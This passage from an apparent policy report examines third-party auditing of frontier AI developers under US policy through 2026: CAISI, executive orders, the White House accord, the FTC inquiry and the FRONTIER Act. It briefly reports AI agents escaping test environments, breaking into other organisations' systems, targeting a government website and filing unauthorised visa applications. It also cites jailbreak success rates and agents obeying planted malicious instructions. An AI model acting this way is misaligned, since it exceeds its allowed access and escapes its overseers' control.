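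Random assignment works best with a large pool of auditors. Once the body excludes people with shares in the developer, recent jobs there or contracts with its rivals, it might find only one or two qualified teams in a specialised subject such as biological weapons. The developer could then guess which team it would get, and the team would know that it was hard to replace. Training more auditors would make random assignment more useful.

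### Government budgets

A government can employ evaluators itself or pay private ones without creating a new regulatory regime, although legislators still have to approve the money. Britain's £66 million for UK AISI shows that a government can support a large team. Public funding removes the need for developers' fees, but ministers and legislators can cut the budget, change the priorities or discourage criticism of an industry they want to attract. A multi-year budget would give evaluators some protection. Without a law requiring access, developers would still control it, as they do with UK AISI.

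### Insurers and customers

An insurer that covers a developer's losses has a reason to want an accurate audit, because it loses money if it underestimates the risk. Brundage and colleagues therefore see insurers as natural clients for auditors. Two of them work for the AI Underwriting Company, which sells insurance for AI and would benefit from this arrangement. Insurers could offer lower premiums to companies that do well in audits without waiting for a law.

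But an insurer's interest ends at its policy limit. If that limit is $500 million, a $1 billion accident and a $100 billion accident cost it the same. It may also accept a weaker audit to win a customer from a competitor. Koivula and Tlaie think insurance would need strong liability laws to work well, since a developer that doesn't expect to pay for the harm it causes has little reason to buy cover. The global scale of some AI risks also makes them harder to insure than car accidents.

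Large customers can demand an audit before they buy. Many companies already ask suppliers for conventional security audits, and some frontier developers undergo them. But a bank or hospital mainly wants to know whether the product will work safely for its own purposes, so it has less reason to pay for an examination of models that the developer uses only internally. It may also accept the cheapest report that satisfies its lawyers.

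Brundage and colleagues recommend that governments, which are also customers, put audit requirements into procurement, with especially strong ones for health and defence. An agency can often do this through its contracts without a new statute. Pressure against the requirement would then come from officials who want the best model quickly and might waive it, or from a developer that could afford to refuse the sale.

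## The White House and federal agencies

A procurement rule affects only companies that want to sell to the government. Presidents can also use existing laws to demand information from any developer, and Joe Biden did so for almost fifteen months. Since January 2025, government agencies have gained more access to unreleased models, but only with the developers' consent. Independent evaluators have had to negotiate their own access.

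### The reporting duty and its repeal

In October 2023 Biden signed an executive order on AI that relied on the Defense Production Act, a 1950 law that gives the president powers over industry for national defence. The order covered models trained with more than 10^26 operations, or more than 10^23 if the training data were mainly biological sequences. A company developing such a model had to tell the government what training it planned, who held the model's weights, how it protected them, and what its red-team tests found.

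This duty gave officials information but not access. Developers decided who ran the tests, no independent evaluator had a right to see the reports, and officials gained no power to delay a release. But companies had more reason to be accurate in these reports than in a system card, because knowingly making a false statement to a federal agency is a crime.

In September 2024 the Commerce Department proposed making the reports quarterly, but it had not finished the rule when Donald Trump returned to office. His administration revoked Biden's order on its first day, according to Mondaq's *New Executive Order Sets Voluntary Framework for AI Oversight and Cybersecurity*. After that, no general federal rule required developers to report their safety tests.

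### From the AI Safety Institute to CAISI

In November 2023 Biden's administration also announced the US AI Safety Institute, within the standards agency NIST. Anthropic and OpenAI agreed in August 2024 to give the institute access to major new models before and after release. These agreements didn't depend on Biden's order, so they continued after it ended.

The largest developers wanted government testing to continue but disagreed about whether it should be compulsory. Transformer's *What AI companies want from Trump* compares the advice they sent the new administration in March 2025. Anthropic thought developers should have to test their systems if there was evidence of critical national security risks. Google wanted voluntary evaluations, a private evaluation industry, and tests by a company's home government that other countries would accept. OpenAI offered to cooperate voluntarily with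 a "reimagined" institute in exchange for protection from state laws on the security of frontier models.

In June 2025 Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick renamed the institute the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), complaining that people had used national security as a pretext for censorship and regulation. He told the centre to test for cyber, biological and chemical risks, and to resist foreign regulation that burdened American companies. Industry sources later told The New York Times that the administration had "sidelined" CAISI, according to Hatheway. But the centre kept its agreements with developers, and its access to models changed less than its public purpose. Within weeks of the renaming, its staff had found serious flaws in ChatGPT Agent.

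The administration's AI Action Plan of July 2025 expanded CAISI's role to include evaluating frontier models for national security risks, in partnership with their developers, and examining Chinese models for security flaws and propaganda. The plan also proposed an event at which academics would test AI systems for vulnerabilities. AGORA's *2025 AI Action Plan* (2025), an entry in a database of AI policy documents, classifies the plan as applying mainly to the government, not to private companies. The plan did not require developers to give outside evaluators access.

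### What CAISI can and cannot do

In May 2026 CAISI announced testing agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI, in addition to those with Anthropic and OpenAI. Such agreements let CAISI staff test a model before its public release and discuss the results privately with the developer.

CAISI doesn't need an agreement to test a model whose weights anyone can download. In September 2025 it published an evaluation of models from the Chinese company DeepSeek. With a common jailbreak, DeepSeek's most secure model complied with 94% of overtly malicious requests, compared with 8% for the American models in the test. Agents built on the DeepSeek model were also 12 times as likely as those built on the American models to follow malicious instructions planted in their tasks. Lutnick used the results to argue against relying on foreign AI. The evaluation shows that CAISI can publish critical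 findings without a developer's approval, but these findings suited the department that oversees CAISI.

CAISI is small for the number of companies it deals with. In March 2024 Congress allotted its predecessor up to $10 million, roughly an eighth of UK AISI's later annual budget. CAISI also has far fewer staff than UK AISI.

NIST sets standards and is not a regulator, and no law lets CAISI demand a model, question a company's employees or stop a release. The Trade Secrets Act also makes it a crime for federal employees to disclose confidential business information without legal authority. If CAISI found a dangerous fault in an unreleased model, it could warn the developer and other officials, but it would usually need the developer's consent to publish the details. CAISI could publish tests of a product already on sale, although a developer angered by the results might then withhold its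 next model.

### From the May 2026 draft to the secret framework

In the spring of 2026 the White House became more interested in testing models before release. Mondaq attributes this to models that could find and exploit serious software vulnerabilities on their own and at scale, including Anthropic's Claude Mythos and OpenAI's GPT-5.5-Cyber. On 4 May The New York Times reported that officials were considering a working group with industry executives to plan government vetting of new models. One option put the National Security Agency (NSA), the White House cyber office and the director of national intelligence in charge of the reviews. A bad result would not necessarily have blocked a release. Hatheway objected that a review without consequences wasn't meaningful oversight, and that the companies under review would help design it.

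Trump planned to sign an executive order on AI on 21 May but called it off hours beforehand. He feared it would "get in the way of" American competitiveness, according to Crowell & Moring's *Executive Order Creates Voluntary Regulatory Regime of Frontier AI Models* (2026). His decision reportedly came after David Sacks, his former AI adviser, raised concerns, according to the lobbying firm BGR's *Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security Executive Order* (2026). It isn't clear what the draft would have required. The Next Web's *Trump signs downsized AI executive order* describes a proposal for 90 days of mandatory testing, but Crowell & Moring thought the draft was similar to the voluntary order that followed.

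Trump signed that order on 2 June. Its text, reproduced in AGORA's *Promoting Advanced AI Innovation and Security* (2026), sets out the following process:

1. The NSA and other agencies develop classified tests of models' hacking abilities. The NSA's director decides which models are capable enough to count as "covered frontier models".
2. A developer may ask the government whether a model it is working on meets that definition.
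3. The developer may give the government access to a covered model for up to 30 days before releasing it to other trusted partners.
4. The government and the developer together choose the partners who get early access, partly so that they can protect critical infrastructure.

The period in the order's third step ends when trusted partners get the model, which could be well before the public does. News reports often described this step as a review in the 30 days before public release. The period is "up to" 30 days with no minimum, so a developer could offer one day. The order expressly rules out using this process to create a mandatory licence or approval.

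CAISI was already testing safeguards before release in 2025, although *Trump's AI Cybersecurity Order* (2026), by the law firm Ropes & Gray, calls the order the administration's "first direct engagement" with evaluating models before deployment. The order mainly shifted the lead to the intelligence and security agencies. NIST, CAISI's parent agency, has only a consulting role in this part of the order. The NSA is well suited to judging cyber threats, since its staff can compare a model's abilities with classified knowledge of real attacks. Independent evaluators have no role in the process and can't check a classified benchmark or repeat its tests.

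Officials also kept the framework they designed under the order secret. In August they told a handful of companies that they would not publish it, people familiar with the meeting told Semafor. Some in the industry worried that companies that had not been briefed might not know enough to take part. The secrecy also means that if a developer announces that the government has reviewed its model, the public can't find out what such a review involves.

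### Officials' objections to outside evaluators

The main argument against slowing developers is competition with China. "The risk of not being first is high," said Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, quoted in Townhall's *President Trump Names Jay Clayton As AI Czar* (2026). He argued that falling behind would increase the dangers from America's adversaries, and that leading would make them easier to address. This argument is a serious objection to a long pause, but a weaker one to an audit that can't block a release.

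In Asianet Newsable's *Trump Names Jay Clayton AI Czar, Head Of 'Super Intelligence Force'*, Clayton says the government promoted aviation and safety at the same time and should do the same with AI. His comparison also supports outside checks, because American aviation grew under compulsory certification, which suggests that an industry can succeed when checks are mandatory. Outside testers can also help the United States compete, because they may find flaws that foreign intelligence services would otherwise exploit.

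Officials also worry that regulation could harm innovation. The June order attributes American progress partly to the removal of "bureaucratic constraints", and Vice President JD Vance praised working with AI companies instead of regulating them (Robles, 2026, *White House unveils 'super intelligence' executive order and industry accord*). But voluntary arrangements can also be burdensome. Adam Thierer of the R Street Institute, a free-market think tank, called the secret framework a "de facto licensing regime" and predicted that it would be more arbitrary than Biden's approach. Companies that need the government's goodwill may feel unable to refuse unpublished requests, which are also harder to plan for than published rules.

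National Law Review suggests that requiring companies to have working controls and independent tests could suit AI better than detailed technical rules, because companies could choose their own methods as the technology changed. Neither side has good figures on the cost. Estimated audit prices are small beside a large developer's budget, but they don't include the time of the company's own researchers or the effect of any delay.

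Some officials distrusted the evaluators. Eastland writes in Bloomberg's *Trump backs independent AI audits in shift toward stronger safety measures* that many safety reviewers' ties to effective altruism had threatened to make outside evaluation a "nonstarter" with Trump. She adds that the movement's supporters generally favour slower AI development because they fear human extinction. An evaluator with that fear might treat ambiguous results as more alarming than they are.

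The personal and financial ties are real. Anthropic employees, for example, have donated to Transluce. But excluding everyone who worries about extinction would not produce neutral evaluators, since a commercial firm that wants repeat business has a reason to favor the developers it evaluates. A public body could accredit evaluators and require them to disclose their interests, but the administration opposes new regulation of that kind. Officials could also have relied more on CAISI, whose staff are government employees.

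Sacks has attacked the people who do outside assessments and, Eastland reports, dismissed their work as "pseudoscience". He is right that parts of the field are immature, and no test can show how likely a future catastrophe is. But the label doesn't fit CAISI's attack on ChatGPT Agent, which exposed flaws that OpenAI then fixed. A claim that an attack works is easy to disprove if it is false. Trump's own June order also depends on evaluation, because it tells the NSA to measure what models can do and to set a threshold.

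### What had changed by September 2026

Trump had earlier dismissed fears of an AI catastrophe as "a hoax". On 29 September, at a White House lunch with Sacks and nearly two dozen technology executives, he signed an accord that endorsed outside auditors.

Since the spring, and following the Hugging Face breach, developers had disclosed more cases in which models went beyond their test environments. Anthropic reported four cases of Claude models getting into other organisations' systems, and Meta disclosed an incident of its own, according to Infosecurity Magazine. OpenAI's agents also targeted an Australian government website. Officials couldn't dismiss these cases as ideology, because they were actual events rather than forecasts about extinction.

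The politics had also changed. Elections were five weeks away, and more than seven in ten voters in a Quinnipiac University poll preferred candidates who backed stricter limits on AI. Anthropic and OpenAI had also made the decision easier by promising to admit outside evaluators. Some evaluators had met with CAISI, and Amodei had dined privately with Trump two days before the lunch.

No published account establishes which of these mattered most. Officials dropped much of their opposition to private evaluators but still opposed making evaluation compulsory. Trump told reporters that AI companies should police themselves.

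### The four layers of the accord

Trump signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence with executives from Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI. "Super intelligence" is the administration's new official term for AI. Microsoft and Amazon, which also train large models, did not sign. The accord describes four layers of controls and audits.

| Layer | What a company should do | What the accord leaves to the company |
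|---|---|---|
| Internal controls | Monitor models' abilities and alignment during training and deployment, including cyber, biological and chemical risks and unintended hacking | Which results are unacceptable |
| Internal team | Check that the controls work and that staff fix any problems | The team's size and authority |
| External auditor or evaluator | Assess whether the controls, monitoring and detection work as intended | The auditor, its access and its methods |
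| Independent board committee | Oversee the internal and external reports and ensure that the company fixes the problems | How the committee responds to a serious finding |

The accord covers training as well as deployment, so it could bring outsiders in much earlier than a test of a finished product does. It also sends the auditor's report to directors who don't run the company day to day, so a safety team that has lost an argument with managers may have another way to be heard.

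The accord doesn't define who qualifies as an independent auditor. The company can choose and pay the auditor, and the government doesn't have to approve the choice. METR, which takes no fee from Anthropic, could qualify, but so could a consultancy that does other work for the company.

The accord also sets no minimum level of access, so a company could arrange an audit with the depth of AAL-3 or one that barely reaches AAL-1. The audit can also be weak because the auditor checks whether controls work "as intended". If a company intends to review 1% of its internal agents' sessions and does so, the control works as intended, even though the company misses whatever happens in the other 99%. To catch this, an auditor would need to judge whether the company's intentions were adequate, which the accord doesn't require.

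The board committee reads the auditor's report, but the accord gives neither the public nor the government a right to see it. Outsiders may have to rely on the company's own summary, as they already do with system cards.

If an audit finds a problem, the committee should make sure the company fixes it. The accord sets no deadline or penalty and doesn't require the company to stop training or withdraw a model. No federal agency supervises compliance. Trump called the document "morally binding", and its text suggests that lawmakers might eventually write its steps into law. National Law Review considers many of these omissions understandable in a short voluntary agreement but calls them the accord's main weakness.

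### What the signatories and the task force have done since

Five days after the signing, Trump created the Super Intelligence Force, a task force led by Clayton. The other leaders are Federal Trade Commission (FTC) chair Andrew Ferguson, Emil Michael of the Defense Department, and Scott Kupor, who runs the federal personnel office. Trump asked them to report within 120 days on AI's risks and opportunities and what the government should do about them.

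The task force adopted its charter on 15 October. If the 120 days began then, the report is due in mid-February 2027 (Stan 2026, *Super Intelligence Force starts work with a 120-day clock*). Clayton and the national cyber director, Sean Cairncross, lead a working group on the accord. The task force also commissioned a study of AI risks from the president's science advisers, whose subjects include "model control and accountability". Members did not discuss any new laws or rules at the first meeting.

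Clayton has experience with this kind of oversight in finance. He chaired the Securities and Exchange Commission from 2017 to 2020, according to Financial Express' *Who is Jay Clayton?*, and the commission supervises the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board, which inspects accounting firms. But he has argued that existing consumer-protection and product-liability laws can deal with harm from AI.

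The task force has been firmer about accident reporting than about audits. Its leaders warned companies that they would not tolerate late notification, and Michael is building a system for developers to report breaches, hacks and jailbreaks to the government. In a series of tests between May and August, Anthropic's agents submitted 20 incomplete visa applications to the State Department. Clayton cites the case in MeriTalk's *AI Czar Calls New Task Force the ‘Cop on the Beat’* as a reason to consider mandatory reporting. Such a rule would restore some of the compulsion that ended with Biden's order, but officials would generally learn about a problem after it had happened and would still depend on the company to notice it.

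On 5 November the Justice Department announced its own task force, which will be the department's main contact with Clayton's group. According to National Law Review's *The Implications of DOJ's New Super Intelligence Task Force*, the task force will write guidance on how to evaluate companies' compliance measures and advise on legislation that avoids "burdensome regulation". The guidance could give developers a reason to commission serious audits if prosecutors treated them as evidence of good faith, though the department has not promised that they will.

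On 3 December officials and the six signatories agreed on the first dates, including 31 December for hiring an auditor and 31 January for setting minimum standards for controls. CNA reports that the companies are also to form their internal teams and announce a process for putting controls in place by the end of December, and that they "will aim" to have a board committee meet by the end of January to review compliance.

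These dates make the accord easier to check, since each company is due to have hired an auditor by the new year. But the minimum standards, which each company writes itself, are not due until a month later, so in the first weeks an auditor may have little to measure the company against. The published milestones also do not specify what an auditor may see or whether anyone outside the company will read the auditor's report.

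Anthropic and OpenAI had promised outside evaluation before they signed the accord, so their programmes are weak evidence that it changed anything, although OpenAI links its November agreements to the accord. Google, Meta and xAI are a better test of its effect because their safety frameworks contained no commitment to an external audit in 2025.

### The Federal Trade Commission's inquiry

One federal agency, the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), can demand information without a developer's consent. On 30 September 2026, the day after the accord, an FTC official confirmed to Reuters that the agency was investigating Anthropic, OpenAI and other AI companies. Axios reported that the inquiry had begun before OpenAI disclosed its part in the Hugging Face breach.

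The FTC enforces federal law against unfair and deceptive business practices. It can issue a civil investigative demand, which requires a company to hand over documents, answer written questions or give testimony. If the company refuses, the FTC can ask a federal court to enforce the demand. Section 6(b) of the FTC Act also lets it order companies to file special reports, even if it doesn't suspect them of breaking the law. In January 2024 it used this power to study the partnerships that Anthropic and OpenAI had with large cloud companies, and it published its staff's findings a year later.

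With these powers, the FTC could require information that METR and Redwood could only request when they investigated the Hugging Face breach. It could demand the missing transcripts and question staff about why the tests continued after the alert in June. OpenAI could challenge a demand as too broad or burdensome, but it could not end the investigation by withdrawing permission.

An FTC investigation is a poor substitute for an audit. FTC lawyers look for violations of consumer law, and a company may have a dangerous internal model without violating any. The lawyers mostly collect existing records and testimony, whereas an evaluator can run new experiments on a model. The FTC also has to keep most of what it obtains confidential, so the public may learn little unless the agency files a case, reaches a settlement or publishes a report.

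The FTC could still give the accord some legal force. For decades it has treated broken privacy promises as deception. If a company falsely told customers that an independent auditor had confirmed its controls, the FTC could bring a similar case. It would have to show that the claim was likely to mislead reasonable customers about something that mattered to them. That would be hard to show for the accord itself, which mostly describes what companies "should" do, but easier for a specific claim in a company's marketing.

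Whether the FTC would bring such a case depends partly on the administration's priorities. The AI Action Plan called for a review of the agency's earlier investigations and orders to ensure they did not unduly burden AI innovation. In December 2025 the FTC cancelled its order against Rytr, a company whose AI tool could write fake customer reviews. Ferguson now oversees the investigation of AI developers while also helping to lead a task force meant to keep them ahead of foreign rivals.

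## Congress, lobbying and the 2026 elections

On 1 July 2025 the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove a ten-year moratorium on state AI laws from a budget bill, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook* (2026). The House had already passed the moratorium, which would have stopped states from enforcing most laws aimed specifically at AI without replacing them with federal safety rules.

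Supporters of preemption, in which federal law displaces state law, then looked for another bill to attach it to. Common Dreams' *Trump Calls for GOP to Ram Through AI Regulation Ban* (2025) reported that in November 2025 House Republican leaders considered adding a ban on state AI rules to the annual defence bill, which Congress nearly always passes. That attempt failed too. By March 2026 supporters hoped to attach preemption to a package of children's online safety bills, according to PYMNTS's *White House, GOP Again Trying to Enact Federal Preemption*.

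After these defeats, some members of Congress proposed a trade in which developers would accept federal duties, including outside audits, in return for fewer separate state rules. The two main House proposals of 2026 offered versions of this trade. Neither has passed, largely because people who want audits disagree about how much state authority to give up for them.

### The three-year freeze

On 4 June 2026 Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, published a 269-page draft of the Great American Artificial Intelligence Act. It would apply to companies with more than $500 million in annual revenue that had trained a frontier model. According to Broadband Breakfast's *AI Preemption Battle Lands in Congress With Substantive Discussion Draft* (2026), each company would publish a safety plan and hire a licensed independent auditor every six months to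 check that it was following the plan. Auditors would have full access to records, staff and systems. The draft would also give CAISI a basis in law and $300 million over three years, about ten times as much per year as Congress allotted its predecessor in 2024.

In exchange, for three years no state could "establish, continue in effect, or enforce" a law specifically regulating the development of any AI model. The Daily Signal's *Lawmakers Introduce Draft of Bill Preempting Some State AI Regulations* quotes the clause and notes that states could still regulate models once they were in use. The federal audit duty would also expire after three years unless Congress renewed it.

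The freeze protected everyone who develops an AI model, even though the duties covered only a handful of companies. *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* (Saxena, 2026) reports that, according to Trahan's office, the freeze would apply to a California law that makes developers publish summaries of their training data, and to parts of another on watermarking. Neither law is mainly about catastrophic risk.

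The House Democratic Commission on AI opposed the draft within hours (DLA Piper, *Unpacking the Great American AI Act*, 2026). Its co-chairs said the text could not "serve as the basis for productive dialogue" (Hendrix, *Unpacking the Great American Artificial Intelligence Act of 2026*, 2026). On 16 June, 203 state lawmakers from 42 states signed a letter warning that technology companies would use the freeze to challenge state laws in court (Broadband Breakfast, *White House Called His AI Bill 'Unfixable'*, 2026). Their fear was reasonable, because the line between developing a model and using it is hard to draw. If a state forbade chatbots to encourage self-harm, for example, a company might argue that it could comply only by retraining its model, and that the state was therefore regulating development.

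The Washington Examiner's *The pitfalls facing the bipartisan AI regulation bill* quotes Sacha Haworth of the Tech Oversight Project, a watchdog group, as saying the draft traded away child safety, civil rights and consumer protection laws "for nothing in return". That overstates the case, since the draft preserved state laws that apply to businesses generally and would have created the first compulsory federal audits of frontier AI. Charlie Bullock made a more precise objection in *Congress Should Do Something* (2026). He considered the draft the best federal framework for frontier safety so far, but thought its preemption was broad enough to make it harmful on balance.

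The sponsors then split the draft because a single bill would have gone to as many as eight House committees. They introduced the safety provisions as the FRONTIER Act, H.R. 9925, on 23 July after seven weeks of consultation.

### Who the FRONTIER Act covers and who would audit them

The U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026) sorts developers into three tiers by training compute, revenue and spending. The financial thresholds apply to a 36-month period and count affiliates, so a laboratory owned by a large company can't qualify as small.

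| Tier | Threshold | Outside check |
|---|---|---|
| Frontier developer | Has trained, or begun to train, a model with more than 10^26 operations | None, but must publish a report with each new model and report serious incidents |
| Large frontier developer | Also has revenue above $50 million and at least $1 billion in AI development spending | Annual audit of whether it follows its own safety framework |
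| Very large frontier developer | Also has revenue above $5 billion and at least $10 billion in AI development spending | Also continuing assessment of whether its framework and safeguards are adequate |

A new Under Secretary of Commerce for AI Security could raise these thresholds but not lower them. If developers learned to build dangerous models with fewer than 10^26 operations, Congress would have to amend the law to cover those models.

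The annual auditor would have to show competence in frontier AI safety but would not need a licence. Neither the auditor nor the developer could have a financial interest in the other, though the developer could pay the auditor a fee that didn't depend on the result. Anthropic's 2025 framework already included a similar yearly procedural review, but the bill would also require an assessment of internal controls.

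Only a licensed "independent verification organisation" could do the deeper assessment. To get a licence, an applicant would submit details of its tests and methods, staff qualifications, subcontractors and procedure for prescribing fixes. The Under Secretary would have to find that the applicant was independent of the AI industry and that every element of its plan was adequate. The Under Secretary would revoke the licence of a verifier that lost its independence, used obsolete methods, or approved models that turned out to have inadequate safeguards. In the last case, a verifier could keep its licence by showing that it had identified the fault and that the developer had ignored its advice.

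The developer would still choose its own verifier, but the Under Secretary could order an extra assessment at any time to reproduce an earlier finding. The possibility of a repeat assessment would give the verifier a reason to be accurate, as repeat measurements did in the Gujarat pollution experiment.

The bill sets no date for licensing the first verifier. A very large developer would have a year to hire a verifier, starting when the Under Secretary had licensed one with room for another client, so a slow or unwilling department could delay the hiring requirement. Annual audits would start a year after the bill became law, or later for a company that had only recently qualified as large.

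### What verifiers would judge, see and report

A verifier would assess whether a model's expected benefits outweigh its catastrophic risk, given the probability and size of both. The bill uses the same threshold for a catastrophe as California's SB 53, which is more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or $1 billion in damage. The incident must also involve help with a weapon, a cyberattack or serious crime without meaningful human oversight, or a model that evades control.

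Suppose a model is expected to bring $200 billion in benefits and has a 1% chance of contributing to a $10 trillion disaster. The expected loss is $100 billion, so on a simple reading of the bill the model passes. At 3%, the expected loss is $300 billion and the model fails. No existing test can distinguish a 1% chance of such a disaster from a 3% chance, and the bill leaves the choice of another method to the licensing rules and the verifiers.

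The bill's access provisions are much stronger than those in the voluntary agreements. Verifiers could request unredacted records, interviews, systems and anything else "reasonably necessary", including material on models that the developer uses only internally. The developer could impose security rules, but they would have to be narrowly tailored, and the verifier would have to describe any significant limits in its report. The bill doesn't specifically guarantee access to weights or training data. A developer could argue that a particular request was not reasonably necessary, and a court might have to decide.

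Verifiers would report at least every six months, sending each report to the Under Secretary and the developer at the same time. The developer would then have 14 days to explain what it had done or planned to do about the recommendations. Within another week, the verifier would give a signed opinion on whether those actions were enough. The developer would publish a summary and a redacted report within 30 days. Officials who thought a redaction was too broad could ask the Under Secretary to review it, and federal officials could read the unredacted report on request. Developers could therefore no longer keep bad findings from the government, as they can under most current contracts.

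Developers that refused access, missed a report or committed similar violations would face civil penalties of up to $1 million a day for each violation. A fine of that size would be severe for a company at the top tier's minimum revenue, which averages about $4.6 million a day, but it would be less than 1% of daily revenue for a company earning $50 billion a year.

The penalties would not clearly apply to a developer that cooperated fully but then declined to fix a fault. The bill requires the Under Secretary to write rules on when corrective action is mandatory, but it does not list failure to follow a verifier's recommendations among the violations. The government's strongest power, an emergency order to suspend or restrict a model, would require an imminent catastrophic risk. Fathom (2026), which supports the bill, wants officials to have more ways to act before that point.

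Verifiers would also have broad immunity from lawsuits over catastrophes involving models they had assessed. An injured person could sue only for wilful misconduct that caused death or serious physical injury, and would need clear and convincing evidence. Without this protection, small nonprofits might refuse the work, since one judgment could bankrupt them. But the immunity also means that a careless verifier would risk losing only its licence.

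The bill's incident reporting rules would cover some cases that California's law misses. Developers would have 72 hours to report a loss of control over a model, even if no one was hurt. The bill doesn't define loss of control, but the breach of Hugging Face would probably have qualified.

### Section 9(b) and Trahan's revision

Under section 9(b), states could not adopt or enforce laws that impose "new substantive obligations" on AI developers for transparency about catastrophic risk, third-party auditing of that risk, or incident reporting. States would keep their general laws, rules for businesses that only use AI, protections for minors and control over their own purchases. The restriction is much narrower than the June draft's three-year freeze, but it has no expiry date. Doug Fiefia, a Republican state lawmaker from Utah, was still criticising the three-year provision at a Washington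 panel on 1 December, according to Keith (2026), in *Panelists Debate Federal Preemption as States Take Lead on AI Regulation*.

The clause protects more companies than the bill regulates, because it defines an AI developer as anyone who builds, trains or owns an AI model. A company below the 10^26 threshold would have no federal duties, but states still could not require an audit of its catastrophic risks.

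On 19 November Trahan published a summary of a revised bill with "floor preemption", under which state laws more protective than the federal one would remain in force. She had not released the full text by 29 November. The revised bill would also expand incident reporting and require disclosure and audits when AI systems help build their successors, according to a Politico report summarised in *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026).

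Obernolte had not agreed to the changes, and Politico reported that Trahan might go ahead without him. His office had presented the July bill as a national framework in *Obernolte, Trahan Introduce Bipartisan FRONTIER Act to Strengthen Oversight of Advanced AI* (2026). A federal floor would let each state add its own rules, giving developers much less of the uniformity they want in exchange for accepting audits.

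### Would a state audit duty survive?

Suppose a state requires every company that has trained a model using more than 10^26 operations to hire an independent auditor each year. The auditor checks whether the company follows its plan for preventing catastrophes, and the company sends the auditor's full report to the state's attorney general.

The July text would almost certainly preempt the state's law, which concerns third-party auditing of catastrophic risk, imposes a substantive duty on developers and fits none of the exceptions. The state's best argument would be that the duty isn't "new" if the law was already in force when Congress acted. But section 9(b) forbids states to "enforce" such laws as well as adopt them. The *Section-by-Section Summary FRONTIER Act* (2026), from the office of Rep. Lori Trahan, also lists existing statutes in California, New York and Illinois, which has its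 own audit law, as targets.

If federal law set a floor, the answer would depend on what it already required of each company. The table assumes that the revised bill keeps the July tiers.

| Company's AI spending over 36 months | Federal outside check | State audit under the July text | State audit under a floor |
|---|---|---|---|
| $300 million | None | Barred | Survives, because it adds an audit where there would be none |
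| $2 billion | Annual audit | Barred | The duty to send the state a full report probably survives, but the audit itself adds little |
| $20 billion, with revenue above $5 billion | Annual audit and six-monthly assessments | Barred | The full report might survive, but the annual audit is weaker than the federal checks |

The last two rows show why it is hard to decide what "more protective" means. The state's law is stricter about who reads the full report, but equally strict or less strict about the audit itself. A court that compared the laws clause by clause might uphold only the reporting duty, while one that compared them as a whole might strike down all of the state's law or none of it. Broadband Breakfast's *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI* (2026) raises the question of who would make that judgement. If the Commerce Department made it, an administration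 hostile to state regulation could weaken the floor without changing the law.

### What each side wants

OpenAI supports mandatory audits but has not endorsed every part of the FRONTIER Act. Its position makes commercial sense, because it already gives outside assessors access and mandatory audits would put the same burden on its rivals. It now accepts more federal oversight than it did in 2025, when it asked for protection from state laws in return for voluntary testing.

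Anthropic has sent members of Congress a draft AI safety bill. Baker Botts' *Anthropic Proposes Its Own AI Safety Bill* (2026) explains that evaluators registered with the Commerce Department would regularly review the largest developers and report certain imminent risks within 72 hours. The department would have to persuade a federal judge to stop a model, whereas the FRONTIER Act would let the Commerce Secretary issue the order before a court rules. Anthropic's draft would override some state laws on disclosure, outside evaluation and incident reporting.

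Trade groups prioritize uniform rules. The Business Software Alliance and the Information Technology Industry Council backed the June draft. The Computer & Communications Industry Association (CCIA) estimates that preemption would save the federal government about $600 billion through 2035, including $561 billion in extra tax revenue from faster AI adoption. CCIA's economist supplied the assumptions behind that figure, so it is weak evidence. The association's chief executive, Matt Schruers, has a stronger argument about audits. He told the December panel that lawmakers should first define what an audit measures and against which standard. The FRONTIER Act leaves much of that to later rules.

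Several safety and technology policy groups became more supportive of the bill after its sponsors narrowed its preemption. Nat Purser of AVERI, the audit think tank, welcomed the change and the auditing provisions but wanted further improvements, according to a statement carried by Capitol Releases. Public Knowledge, a consumer group that had criticised the June freeze, endorsed the new version. Daniel King of the Foundation for American Innovation, a think tank, calls the bill the most promising proposal so far because it licenses verifiers instead of fixing technical standards in law.

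Civil-rights, consumer and labour groups stand to lose more from preemption and gain less from these audits. A verifier under the FRONTIER Act would look for catastrophic risks, so it would have no duty to report that a model discriminates against job applicants or exposes private data. Public Citizen, a consumer group, objected in *Obernolte-Trahan Bill Strips States Authority to Protect Consumers, Workers, and Children* that the June draft left oversight to a federal government that had repeatedly failed to act. The AFL-CIO, the largest American union federation, also criticised the draft's preemption. Alan Butler of the Electronic Privacy Information Center, a civil liberties group, wants Congress to match the strongest state protections. The July bill preserves general civil-rights and privacy law, which answers part of the concern.

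### Lobbying and election money

Companies have to disclose what they spend on lobbying the federal government. For 2025, Meta reported spending about $26 million, and Anthropic and OpenAI reported about $3 million each. The filings list the bills and subjects that lobbyists discussed but don't show how much was spent on each. Meta also lobbies on privacy, competition and children's safety, so its total is a poor measure of how much it lobbied on audits.

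The election money was larger. Leading the Future, a super PAC that favours a national framework over separate state rules, said it had raised $125 million in 2025, including pledges. Super PACs can spend unlimited amounts on elections if they don't coordinate with candidates. Leading the Future's federal filings for 2025 show that the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz gave about $25 million, and that Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, and his wife Anna together gave about the same. The Brockmans gave as individuals, so their donations don't establish OpenAI's position on any bill.

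On the other side, Anthropic announced a $20 million gift in February 2026 to Public First Action, a nonprofit that supports candidates of both parties who favour AI safeguards. The group opposes preemption unless Congress passes strong federal rules. Nonprofits like it don't generally have to name their donors, so public filings understate how much individual companies and people contributed. The 2025 filings also predate most of the campaign, and committees' reports on the campaign's final weeks were not due until 3 December 2026.

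The effect of this money is hard to infer. Super PACs often back candidates who are likely to win anyway. If a group supports 20 candidates and 18 of them would have won without help, it can advertise a 90% success rate without having changed any results. Party loyalty, the economy and opinions of Trump also influenced these races. Fiefia beat a sitting Utah state senator by 39 percentage points in June, after the White House had opposed his AI safety bill. This suggests that supporting such a bill didn't ruin a Republican's candidacy, but the result of one state primary doesn't explain why people voted as they did.

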